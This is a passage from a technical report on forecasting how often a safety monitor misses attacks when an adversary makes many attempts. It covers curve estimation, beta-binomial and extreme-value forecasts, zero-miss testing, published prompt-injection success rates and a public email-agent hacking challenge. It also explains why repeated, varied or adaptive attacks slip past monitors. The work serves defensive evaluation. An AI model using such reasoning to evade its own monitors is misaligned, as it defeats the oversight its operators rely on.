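for the chance of at least one miss at a goal with miss rate m. The second derivative of g is −n(n − 1)(1 − m)ⁿ⁻², which is never positive for m between 0 and 1. The function is therefore concave: its graph bends downwards and never rises above any of its tangent lines. Take the tangent at p, the average miss rate. For every goal,

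g(m) ≤ g(p) + g′(p)(m − p).

Now average both sides over the goals. The average of m is p, so the last term averages to zero, which leaves

average of g(m) ≤ g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of concave functions. The right-hand side is the even monitor's curve.

Suppose an adversary has 100 attempts at one of two goals. If the monitor misses 1% of attempts at each goal, the adversary has a 63% chance of success whichever it pursues. If the monitor instead misses 2% at one goal and none at the other, the average miss rate is still 1%, but the chance of success is 87% at the weak goal and zero at the strong one, for an average of 43%. Doubling the miss rate at the weak goal raises the chance there only from 63% to 87%, because many of the extra misses occur in campaigns that would have succeeded anyway.

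The average also has a lower limit of p, because making more attempts cannot reduce the chance of a miss, so g(m) is at least m. The all-or-nothing monitor reaches this limit. If a reader knows only that a monitor has a 99% detection rate, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts at one goal succeeds could therefore be anywhere from 1% to 63%. The simple formula gives the top of that range, so under these conditions it can overstate the risk but not understate it.

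### When the adversary changes the kind of attack

That reassurance depends on the adversary drawing every attempt independently from the same pool of attacks. Suppose that every goal has a list of 100 attacks, exactly one of which passes. An adversary who works through the list without repeats has a 50% chance of success within 50 attempts, compared with 39.5% on the even monitor's curve, which was supposed to be the worst case. The adversary doesn't have to learn anything about the monitor to do this.

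A new kind of attack can also change the average. The inequality takes p as given, but p depends on the mixture of attacks in the test set, and the adversary doesn't have to use that mixture. UK AISI found miss rates ranging from 0.2% to 23% for a single monitor, depending on the test attacks. With ten independent attempts and equal miss rates across goals, the chance of at least one miss is 2% at the lowest rate and 93% at the highest. An evaluator who measured 0.2% and applied the formula would greatly underestimate the risk from an adversary who switched to the other kind of attack.

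Changing goals has a similar effect. Some adversaries need to achieve only one of many goals, such as copying any one of a company's databases. If such an adversary makes one attempt at each of 100 randomly chosen goals, each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, and the probability of at least one success is 63% against each of the three monitors. The all-or-nothing monitor's flat curve therefore protects a company only against adversaries who keep trying for the same goal.

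### How exponential curves average to a power law

From 100 attempts onwards, the chance that the graded monitor flags every attempt falls by about a fifth with each tenfold increase in n, from 78% to 63% to 50%. Because the chance shrinks by the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten, it follows a power law. The even monitor's chance of flagging every attempt shrinks by a fixed factor with each additional attempt, which is exponential decay and much faster.

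The graded monitor's power law is surprising at first because the decay is exponential at each individual goal. The same puzzle arose in research on language models that make many attempts at a set of tasks. The average failure rate often fell as a power law in the number of attempts n, although the failure rate for any one task with success rate m is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in existing data that both patterns held at once and worked out when this happens.

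Their explanation concerns the tasks with the lowest success rates. For a monitor, these are the goals where it almost never misses. Let f(m) be the density of miss rates across goals, so that the area under f between two values is the share of goals with miss rates in that range. The theorem has two directions. If the density behaves like a power of m near zero,

f(m) ≈ C m^(b−1), with C and b positive,

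then for large n the average chance of no miss is approximately

C Γ(b) n^(−b).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers, and Γ(b) is a constant once b is known. Conversely, if the average chance of no miss follows a power law with exponent b, the density must behave like m^(b−1) near zero. This converse also requires that the density be reasonably smooth near zero and that no block of goals have a miss rate of exactly zero.

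After n attempts, the adversary has probably succeeded at goals with miss rates well above 1/n and failed at goals with miss rates well below it. The average chance of no miss is therefore close to the share of goals with miss rates below 1/n. If the density of miss rates m near zero is a power of m, that share is (C/b) n^(−b), a power law in n. The graded monitor shows how good the approximation is.

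| Attempts (n) | Goals with a miss rate below 1/n | Average chance of no miss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 50% |

The proof starts from the average chance of no miss, which is the integral of (1 − m)ⁿ f(m) over all miss rates. For large n, (1 − m)ⁿ is negligible unless m is on the order of 1/n or smaller, where it almost equals e^(−nm). Replacing f(m) with C m^(b−1) and substituting u = nm turns the integral into C n^(−b) times the integral of u^(b−1) e^(−u), and that last integral is Γ(b) by definition.

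The graded monitor's miss rates follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, whose density behaves like m^(−0.9) near zero, so b is 0.1 and the monitor's chance of flagging all n attempts is about 1.25 n^(−0.1). The even monitor has no goals with miss rates near zero, so its chance decays exponentially. The all-or-nothing monitor has a block of goals with a miss rate of exactly zero, so its curve levels off.

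The exponent b determines how much protection remains at large budgets. If miss rates were spread uniformly between 0 and 2%, the average would still be 1% but b would be 1, and the chance of at least one miss would be 57% at 100 attempts and 95% at 1,000. The smaller b is, the more goals crowd close to zero and the more slowly the curve rises. (One remark by Feng and colleagues has this the wrong way round, saying that a small exponent means risk grows rapidly, but their own formula agrees with the account here.)

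The average miss rate and the long-run shape of the curve therefore depend on different goals. Nearly two-fifths of the graded monitor's misses on single attempts come from the 2.5% of goals where its miss rate exceeds 10%. Those goals have a large effect on its detection rate but hardly affect the curve beyond 100 attempts, because by then the adversary has almost certainly succeeded at them. At 10,000 attempts, the curve depends on whether the miss rate for goals where the monitor is strong is one in a thousand or one in a million, a difference that barely affects the detection rate.

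The model results in Schaeffer and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest. One dataset covered small language models attempting 128 mathematics problems, with 10,000 attempts at each. The other covered repeated attempts to get 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, to comply with 159 harmful requests. The fitted exponents ran from 0.19 to 0.37 for the mathematics and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the harmful requests. An exponent of 0.3 means that each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of tasks where every attempt has failed. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open model whose failure rate fell faster than any power law. Attackers succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the average decline.

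A power law can describe such data only up to some value of n. A test set contains a finite number of goals, so its curve is an average of finitely many exponentials. Once n is large enough, the goal with the lowest nonzero miss rate dominates, and the curve either decays exponentially or levels off at the share of goals the adversary can never reach. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that benchmark designers help produce the pattern by choosing tasks of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report a striking pattern than a dull one. Their data on harmful requests was also not quite a set of independent attempts, because testers drew responses in batches of 60 and stopped once one succeeded. None of this affects the theorem, which establishes what follows if miss rates have a certain distribution. Whether a particular monitor's miss rates have that distribution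 has to be tested.

### The simple formula and Claude Opus 4.5

Some developers publish attack success rates at several attempt budgets, so readers can check the equal-rate formula against real results. One well-known set of rates covers prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The rates measure how often the model followed such instructions, not how often a monitor would have flagged the attempts, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same.

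The figures appeared in a chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) lists the chart's values for all five models. The table compares these values with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate if every goal is equally hard.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts: measured | 10 attempts: equal rates | 100 attempts: measured | 100 attempts: equal rates |
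|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | Over 99.9% |

The formula overshoots every time, as the concavity argument predicts when goals differ in difficulty. For Opus 4.5, it is fairly close at ten attempts but 36 percentage points too high at 100. The equal per-attempt rate that would produce the model's measured figures falls from 4.7% at one attempt to 4.0% at ten and 1.0% at 100.

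Differences between goals may not be the only reason the curve flattens. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, the security company Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that thousands of expert testers had submitted to a public competition, and selected those that worked on several models. Anthropic does not specify whether the 100 attempts used 100 different attacks or included repeats and close variants. Repeats would also flatten the curve, because a second attempt with the same attack often has the same outcome as the first. Gray Swan's selection also explains why the single-attempt rates are fairly high. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* described each attempt as a "very strong" attack, so the 4.7% rate does not apply to ordinary attacks.

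Three points also do not determine the rest of the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers of Opus 4.5 succeed on 7.5% of attempts at 63% of the goals and never at the remaining 37%. The curve would then pass through 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, close to the published values, and stay at 63% with more attempts. Now suppose that attackers succeed at the remaining goals on one in 10,000 attempts. The value at 100 attempts rises only to 63.3%, which no realistic test could distinguish from 63.0%, but the value at 10,000 attempts would be 86%. The published figures fit both assumptions, so we cannot tell from them whether the hardest goals are impossible or just take many more attempts. Fitting a distribution to the results for each goal can narrow the possibilities, but it cannot reveal success rates far below what the test could observe.

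Newer models start from much lower attack success rates. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, though on a different benchmark.

### When rankings cross

If robustness curves can have different shapes, the monitor that is better at one attempt may be worse at 100. Suppose one monitor misses 0.1% of attacks at every goal, while a second misses every attack at 2% of goals and none at the rest. Their detection rates are 99.9% and 98%, so a buyer comparing them will choose the first. That choice is right for up to 20 independent attempts at one goal. From 21 attempts onwards, the second monitor is less likely to miss at least one attack. At 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 63% for the first monitor and 2% for the second.

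The monitor with the lower average miss rate does better at one attempt, but the monitor with more goals at or near a zero miss rate does better over many attempts. The curves cross when these are different monitors. If attempts are independent, the curves cannot cross when one monitor has a lower miss rate at every goal, because its chance of a miss is then lower at every goal for any number of attempts. An evaluator can tell whether the curves cross from the results for each goal, but not from the two overall detection rates alone.

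Feng and colleagues found a crossing in practice, though between attack methods rather than defences. They compared two methods of getting OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to comply with the 159 harmful requests in a standard benchmark. The method with the lower success rate on a single attempt overtook the other by 15 attempts. By 200 attempts it succeeded on 83% of requests against 67%, and by 1,000 on 93% against 75%. A developer who ranked the methods by single-attempt success would have underrated the one that is more dangerous over many attempts. The same reversal can occur between two monitors facing one attack method, because it depends only on how success rates vary across goals.

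The prompt-injection chart shows that two models with nearly the same attack success rate at one attempt can end up several points apart after more attempts. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rises from 12.5% at one attempt to 92.0% at 100, while GPT-5.1's rises from 12.6% to 87.8%. The chart is weaker evidence that the curves cross, because a gap of 0.1 percentage points is too small to establish that Gemini 3 Pro was really ahead at the start. Crossings in other published results may not be reliable either.

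Anthropic also tested Claude models that operate a computer, using an automated attacker that refined its attacks over up to 200 attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in extended thinking mode, adding safeguards lowered the attacker's success rate at one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. At 200 attempts, the rate was 92.9% with the safeguards (13 of 14 goals) and 85.7% without them (12 of 14). That difference of one goal is too small to show that the safeguards made the attacks more successful. More plausibly, they made each attempt less likely to succeed but gave little protection against an attacker with 200 tries.

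## Estimating the curve from a limited number of tests

An evaluator observes only the number of attempts and misses at each goal, and has to estimate the monitor's miss rates from them. These counts are enough to estimate the robustness curve up to the number of attempts tested per goal. To estimate the curve beyond that number, the evaluator has to assume something about how miss rates vary between goals. A test with no misses gives only an upper limit on the risk.

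### Within the tested budget

Suppose an evaluator makes t independent attempts at a goal and the monitor misses c of them. For any n up to t, the evaluator can work out what would have happened to an adversary who made only n of those attempts, chosen at random. There are C(t, n) ways to choose them, and C(t − c, n) of these contain no miss. The estimated probability of at least one miss in n attempts is therefore

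1 − C(t − c, n) / C(t, n).

The average over all goals is the estimated robustness curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) traces this combinatorial estimator to a 2021 benchmark of programming problems. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test. The table shows it applied to four goals with ten tests each.

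| Goal | Misses in 10 tests | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 1 | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| D | 4 | 40% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Average | | 12.5% | 36.9% | 50% |

At goal C, 126 of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten tests leave out the single miss, so the estimated chance of at least one miss in five attempts is 50%. Putting the observed miss rate of 10% into the formula 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. This formula gives estimates that are too low on average because (1 − m)ⁿ, the chance of no miss, is a convex function of the miss rate m, so random errors in m raise its average estimate. Pooling all 40 tests into one miss rate of 12.5% overestimates the average chance across the four goals, giving 49% for five attempts, because it treats the goals as equally hard.

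The estimates become much less precise as n approaches the number of tests. For a goal with a true miss rate of 1% and 100 tests, formulas in Kazdan and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1 percentage point at n = 1 and 48 points at n = 100. At n = 100, the estimate for a single goal is 100% if the monitor missed anything and 0% otherwise, so the average across goals is precise only if there are many goals.

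Confidence intervals should reflect that attempts at the same goal share its difficulty and do not count as separate evidence about other goals. An evaluator can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The evaluator draws goals at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, keeps all the results for each goal drawn, and recomputes the curve. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values at each number of attempts forms the interval. If there are 100 goals with 100 tests each, and 63 goals have at least one miss, the interval for the chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts runs from about 54% to 72%. It is wide for 10,000 tests because they cover only 100 goals.

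Some evaluators also redraw the individual attempts within each goal. This biases the interval downwards, because a redraw can lose a goal's only miss but cannot add a miss to a goal that had none. In a simulation reported in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), such intervals contained the true value in only 4% of datasets.

### Why simple extrapolation fails

The combinatorial estimator works only up to n = t, since you can't choose 1,000 attempts from 100. Putting each goal's observed miss rate into the formula 1 − (1 − c/t)ⁿ gives estimates beyond that limit, but it treats any goal without an observed miss as safe for every n, because that goal's estimated miss rate is zero.

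The graded monitor from the previous section shows how large the error can be. If an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each goal, the monitor will catch every attempt at about 78% of them. The forecast can never rise above 22%, however many attempts the adversary makes, but the true probability of at least one miss is 37% at 1,000 attempts and 50% at 10,000.

Another common method plots the estimated curve on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line to it and extends the line. Kazdan and colleagues find four faults in this log-log regression. Ordinary regression assumes the points are independent, but all the points on an estimated curve come from the same counts of misses. It also assumes the points are equally precise, which they are not. The curve may not follow a power law, and if it does, the straight part may begin only beyond the tested range.

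A simple example reproduces the last fault. Suppose nine-tenths of the goals are easy, with miss rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and miss rates for the rest follow the graded monitor's distribution. The easy goals cause most of the early fall in the chance of no miss. A line fitted to that chance at one and ten attempts forecasts a 0.6% chance that the monitor will flag all of 10,000 attempts. The true chance is 5%, nearly all of it from the hard goals. The line overstates the risk here, and in the data that Kazdan and colleagues examined, regression often forecast success rates above 100%.

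### Fitting a distribution of miss rates

Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how miss rates are distributed across goals and calculate the curve from that distribution. They assume a Beta distribution, written here as Beta(b, d), so that b is the power-law exponent from the previous section. If a goal's miss rate comes from this distribution, the probability of exactly c misses in t tests is

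C(t, c) × B(c + b, t − c + d) / B(b, d),

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator multiplies the probabilities for all the goals together and finds the values of b and d that make the product largest. The chance of no miss in n attempts is then a product of n fractions, as it was for the graded monitor:

d/(b + d) × (d + 1)/(b + d + 1) × …

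This method assigns some risk even to a goal with no observed misses. With the graded monitor's values, b = 0.1 and d = 9.9, the model predicts that 78% of goals will show no miss in 100 tests. For each of those goals, the estimated chance of a miss on the next attempt is 0.1/110, or 0.09%, which is small but adds up over thousands of attempts.

To test the method, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks, which included programming contests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They applied the method to a small part of the data and forecast the success rate at up to 1,000 attempts. Their forecasts were more accurate than those from log-log regression or from an earlier fitting method by Schaeffer and colleagues. Schaeffer's method sorted the observed rates into bins and consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts.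 For some models, the mean squared error of the new method was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

Part of the method is a rule for choosing what to test next. Among the goals with the fewest misses so far, the evaluator picks the one with the fewest attempts. Tests at easy goals are mostly wasted, because those goals hardly affect the curve at large budgets. If the evaluator knew the true miss rates and used the simple plug-in formula, the most precise forecast would come from giving each goal a number of tests proportional to

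√(m(1 − m)²ⁿ⁻¹).

This expression is largest at m = 1/(2n). For a forecast at 100 attempts, a goal with a miss rate of 0.5% should get about thirty times as many tests as a goal with a miss rate of 5%.

The rule helps less with a good monitor. In simulations, Kazdan and colleagues saw the largest gains when most problems were easy and a few were very hard. When most were hard, the rule spread the tests almost evenly and had little or no advantage. A monitor with a 99% detection rate probably resembles the second case, because most goals will show no misses for a long time. Even on their real data, Kazdan and colleagues had trouble separating the benefit of the rule from that of the fitting method.

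All of this assumes that each goal has a fixed miss rate and that attempts are independent, which excludes adversaries who learn from earlier verdicts. The method also assumes that miss rates follow a Beta distribution across goals. Even with unlimited tests on a fixed set of goals, it converges only on the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may still give the wrong curve.

### Anchoring the forecast to a measured point

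Feng and colleagues reduce the dependence on the fitted distribution by using it only for the slope of the curve. They also fit a beta-binomial model, but they start the forecast from the measured value at t attempts. Let P(n) be the probability of at least one miss in n attempts. For large n, the chance of no miss is close to K n^(−b), where K is a constant that depends on b and d. Dividing the chance at n attempts by the chance at t attempts cancels K, which leaves

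P(n) ≈ 1 − (1 − P(t)) × (t/n)^b.

For the graded monitor, P(100) is 22% and b is 0.1, so the formula gives a forecast of 51% at 10,000 attempts, close to the true 50%. An error in b matters more the further the forecast extends. If the evaluator had estimated b as 0.15, the forecast would have been 61%.

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attack methods, two older models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true success rates. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request, forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and repeated the draw five times. Over the 12 combinations, the anchored forecast had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in forecast. In one typical case, the true rate was 92.6%, the anchored forecast was 89.4% and the plug-in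 forecast was 77.2%.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than forecasting for a good monitor would be. In half of the combinations, the true success rate at 1,000 attempts was above 97%, so any method that forecast a high number did well. According to the fitted distributions, the average success rate of a single attempt was at least 3% in every combination, but at a miss rate of 1% or less, 100 tests per goal would find fewer misses and the estimate of b would be less certain. Most of the errors were also in the dangerous direction, with the forecast too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, by as much as 6 points, and too high in only 2.

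The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. The poor fits tended to have too many requests on which nearly all attempts failed or nearly all succeeded. An evaluator can look for this problem by comparing the fitted curve with the combinatorial estimate inside the tested range. If the two disagree there, the evaluator has no good reason to trust the curve's forecast beyond that range.

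Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because a Beta distribution includes no goals with a miss rate of exactly zero, which means every curve it produces eventually climbs towards 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of goals is unbreakable, so the curve levels off below 100%. It may be impossible to tell from the tests which version is right, as is the case with the published figures for Claude Opus 4.5.

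Dividing the tests among more goals made little difference to the error. With about 8,000 tests in total, the mean error was 2.27 points for 40 goals with 200 tests each and 2.15 points for 159 goals with 50 tests each. In a simulation with 10,000 tests and no limit on the number of goals, Feng and colleagues estimated b most precisely with about 10 tests on each of 1,000 goals. Evaluators who can write more goals should generally do so before adding tests to existing ones.

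The formula can also be turned round to estimate how many attempts an adversary needs for a given chance of success, s:

n ≈ t × ((1 − P(t)) / (1 − s))^(1/b).

Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate how many attempts would be needed for 95% success in three cases. They forecast 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The estimate becomes unreliable when b is small. For the graded monitor, the formula gives about 90 trillion attempts with b = 0.1 but about 7 trillion with b = 0.11. When the curve is this flat, an evaluator does better to report the probability of a miss at a stated number of attempts.

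### The worst of many different attacks

An adversary who can rehearse needs only one attack that passes reliably, so the relevant quantity is the highest q among all the attacks it tries, where q is again an attack's probability of passing on a fresh run. The highest q in a small test will usually be lower than the highest in a much larger search.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this maximum with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They worked with language models and harmful queries, but the steps would be the same for attacks on a monitor:

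1. Estimate q for every attack in the test set.
2. Convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), which spreads values near zero over a wide range.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of attacks that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer attacks, such as the best one in 100,000.

A straight line on this plot means that −ln q shrinks by a constant factor each time the search becomes ten times larger. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 attacks, the highest pass rate q is 0.1% and the tenth-highest is 0.01%. These give −ln q values of 6.9 and 9.2, so going from the best in 100 to the best in 1,000 cuts −ln q by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the best of 10,000 attacks will have a −ln q of about 5.2, or a pass rate of 0.6%, and the best of 100,000 will have a pass rate of about 2%, which is about 20 times the highest in the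 test.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer to each query. They used sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, all from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were that close. The average error was still about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the others must have been very far off.

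For safety, underestimating the maximum is worse than overestimating it. In a comparison, the extreme-value method underestimated the maximum 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

The same approach can forecast a point on the robustness curve. If the adversary tries n different attacks once each, and the verdicts are independent given the values of q, the probability of at least one miss is

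1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ).

Jones and colleagues found that this probability can be high even when every q is low. Their forecasts of it from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) later used the forecast to predict the probability that a model's reply to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that it assumes the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores later.

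The second assumption is harder to defend for monitors. Suppose one attack in 10,000 uses a format the monitor cannot read. A test of 1,000 attacks has a 90% chance of containing none of these, in which case the line describes only ordinary attacks. A search through 100,000 attacks will include about ten. No method of fitting the line can correct for attacks that are missing from the test data.

Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis also helps explain why the original forecasts were more often too high than too low. Random variation in the top few scores tends to make the forecast too high, while a missing kind of attack makes it too low, so the direction of the total error depends on which effect is larger. They propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it so that the pattern in its common failures extends to its rare ones. In two artificial test settings, this cut the squared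 forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, used a random 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries for evaluation, and reliably forecast the worst case among the rest. But a random split gives both sets the same mixture of queries, so the study did not test what happens when a new kind of query appears.

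Estimating q directly can take millions of runs when the pass rate is as low as one in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by repeatedly moving samples towards partly written outputs that look more likely to end in the rare event. If the monitor is deterministic, q is either 0 or 1 and doesn't show how close a caught attack came to passing. The evaluator could instead use the suspicion score and forecast whether the lowest score among n attacks will fall below the threshold. However, a score that runs only from 0 to 100 may not produce a straight line near its limits, and Schwarzer and Niekum list bounded scores among the cases where the first assumption fails.

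### When the tests find no miss

If a monitor flags every test attack, the combinatorial estimate is zero at every budget, and so is the estimate from every bootstrap resample. The evaluator can still ask how high the miss rate could be before a test with no misses would be surprising.

If the miss rate is p, the chance of T independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)ᵀ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

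(1 − p)ᵀ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives T × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. The upper limit is therefore about 3/T, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tests without a miss, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. The 95% means that if the miss rate were above 1%, 300 tests without a miss would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true.

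Suppose a developer wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the chance of any miss in 100 independent attempts is at most 5%. By the Šidák correction, the miss rate per attempt then has to be at most 0.0513%. Putting this into the equation gives

T = 100 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 5,840.

Supporting the claim therefore takes about 5,840 tests, and the monitor has to flag every one. Each test should also use a newly drawn goal. If the evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 58 goals, the results for the same goal are related, so 5,800 tests without a miss may contain much less information than the formula assumes. A monitor that misses every attempt at 4% of goals and flags every attempt at the rest would have a 9% chance of passing such a test.

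The figure of 5,840 also depends on the adversary's attempts being independent. The np bound avoids that assumption but requires a miss rate of at most 0.05%, which takes about 5,990 clean tests to show. Neither figure applies if the adversary's attacks are better than the testers' were.

### Testing whole campaigns

Alternatively, the evaluator can treat each campaign as a single test. In a campaign, a tester or an automated attacker makes up to 100 attempts at one goal, and the evaluator records only whether the monitor missed any of them. If the chance of at least one miss in a campaign is 5%, the chance of no misses in T campaigns is 0.95ᵀ, which first falls below 5% at T = 59.

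Fifty-nine campaigns of 100 attempts come to 5,900 attempts, so testing by campaign doesn't reduce the total, but it requires no assumption about how the attempts within a campaign are related. They can be near-copies of one another or a list without repeats, and the attacker can choose each one after seeing the monitor's verdict on the previous one. The table gives the number of tests needed for other claims, all at 95% confidence and with no misses allowed.

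| Highest chance of any miss in a campaign | Campaigns needed | Single tests needed, 100 attempts per campaign | Single tests needed, 1,000 attempts per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2,840 | 28,400 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,840 | 58,400 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,800 | 298,000 |

The columns for single tests assume that attempts are independent. The number of campaigns doesn't depend on their length, but the total number of attempts grows in proportion to it.

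A good monitor can easily fail such a test. If the true chance of a miss per campaign is 1%, a fifth of the claimed limit, the monitor has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 campaigns without a miss. An evaluator can allow for this by accepting some misses and running more campaigns. Supporting the 5% claim takes 93 campaigns if one may contain a miss, and 124 if two may. The evaluator has to choose the number of campaigns and allowed misses before testing. Running 59 campaigns, seeing one miss and then adding 34 more is the same mistake as adding participants to an experiment until the result is significant.

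The campaigns also have to be independent of one another and typical of the ones the monitor will face. If a single team runs all 59 with the same few ideas, the result mostly measures how the monitor handles those ideas. The limit also applies to a campaign with a randomly chosen goal, so a monitor that always fails at 4% of goals can still meet it, even though an adversary who knows which goals those are will succeed every time.

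### Six thousand failed attempts

A public challenge in 2026 shows how much a long run of failed attacks can establish. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes giving an AI agent called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, and inviting readers of a technology forum to trick it into revealing the secrets. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had about fifteen lines of instructions on keeping them safe. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that the challenge ended with no leak after 6,000 attempts. Fiu was an agent defending itself, not a monitor, but the same arithmetic applies.

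By the rule of three, the success rate of a single attempt was at most 3/6,000, or 0.05%, with 95% confidence. The table shows what this limit allows for further attempts of the same kind, if they are independent.

| Further attempts | Upper limit on the chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 6,000 | 95% |

The last row follows from the definition of the limit. At that success rate, 6,000 attempts have a 5% chance of all failing, so the next 6,000 have a 95% chance of at least one success. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but we can't tell from the challenge. If each participant counts as one campaign, the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, for a campaign by a similar person. Those campaigns were short, averaging three emails.

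The limit also assumes that the attempts were independent and that Fiu treated each one the same way, which it did not. Irarrázaval, writing after 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders, reports that Fiu began to skip emails that looked repetitive after a few hundred attacks, and that he had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. An agent in ordinary use would have no such warning. One participant sent 20 variations of an attack in four minutes, and their outcomes were probably closely related. If only half of the 6,000 emails amounted to independent attempts on an unsuspecting agent, the limit doubles to 0.1%.

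The rules also determined which attacks the result covers. According to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), Fiu read its email every three hours and did not reply to failed attempts, so participants learned little from a failure. The organiser limited or banned automated mass-sending. The $1,000 prize may not have been enough to attract weeks of work from an expert. Irarrázaval notes that most attacks were single emails, and considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 messages with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. Willison warns that the 6,000 failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail, and still advises against using such an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

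## Testing against adversaries who learn from the monitor's answers

Participants in the email challenge learned almost nothing from a failed attempt, because Fiu did not reply. Other adversaries may see that the monitor blocked an action, read an error message that explains why, or find the suspicion score in a log. An adaptive adversary uses these answers to choose its next attempt. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks does not show how much the answers help.

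Statisticians study a similar problem called adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst asks many questions of the same data and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. The more the answers reveal about the data, the more this process can mislead the analyst. The same reasoning applies to monitors. It is fairly reassuring when the adversary sees only "pass" or "block", but offers no reassurance when the adversary sees scores or has a copy of the monitor.

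### Why a holdout set wears out

An analyst who builds a predictive model usually sets aside part of the data, called the holdout set, to check the model on cases not used to build it. The first check is sound. But if the analyst adjusts the model in response to the result and checks it again on the same set, the model now depends partly on chance features of that set, so its score may be too high.

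*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Kaggle, a company that runs prediction contests. Teams submit a model, see its score on a fixed test set, and submit again. At the end, Kaggle scores each team's best entries on data it has not used before. The comparison often shows that teams have fitted their models to chance patterns in the reused test set.

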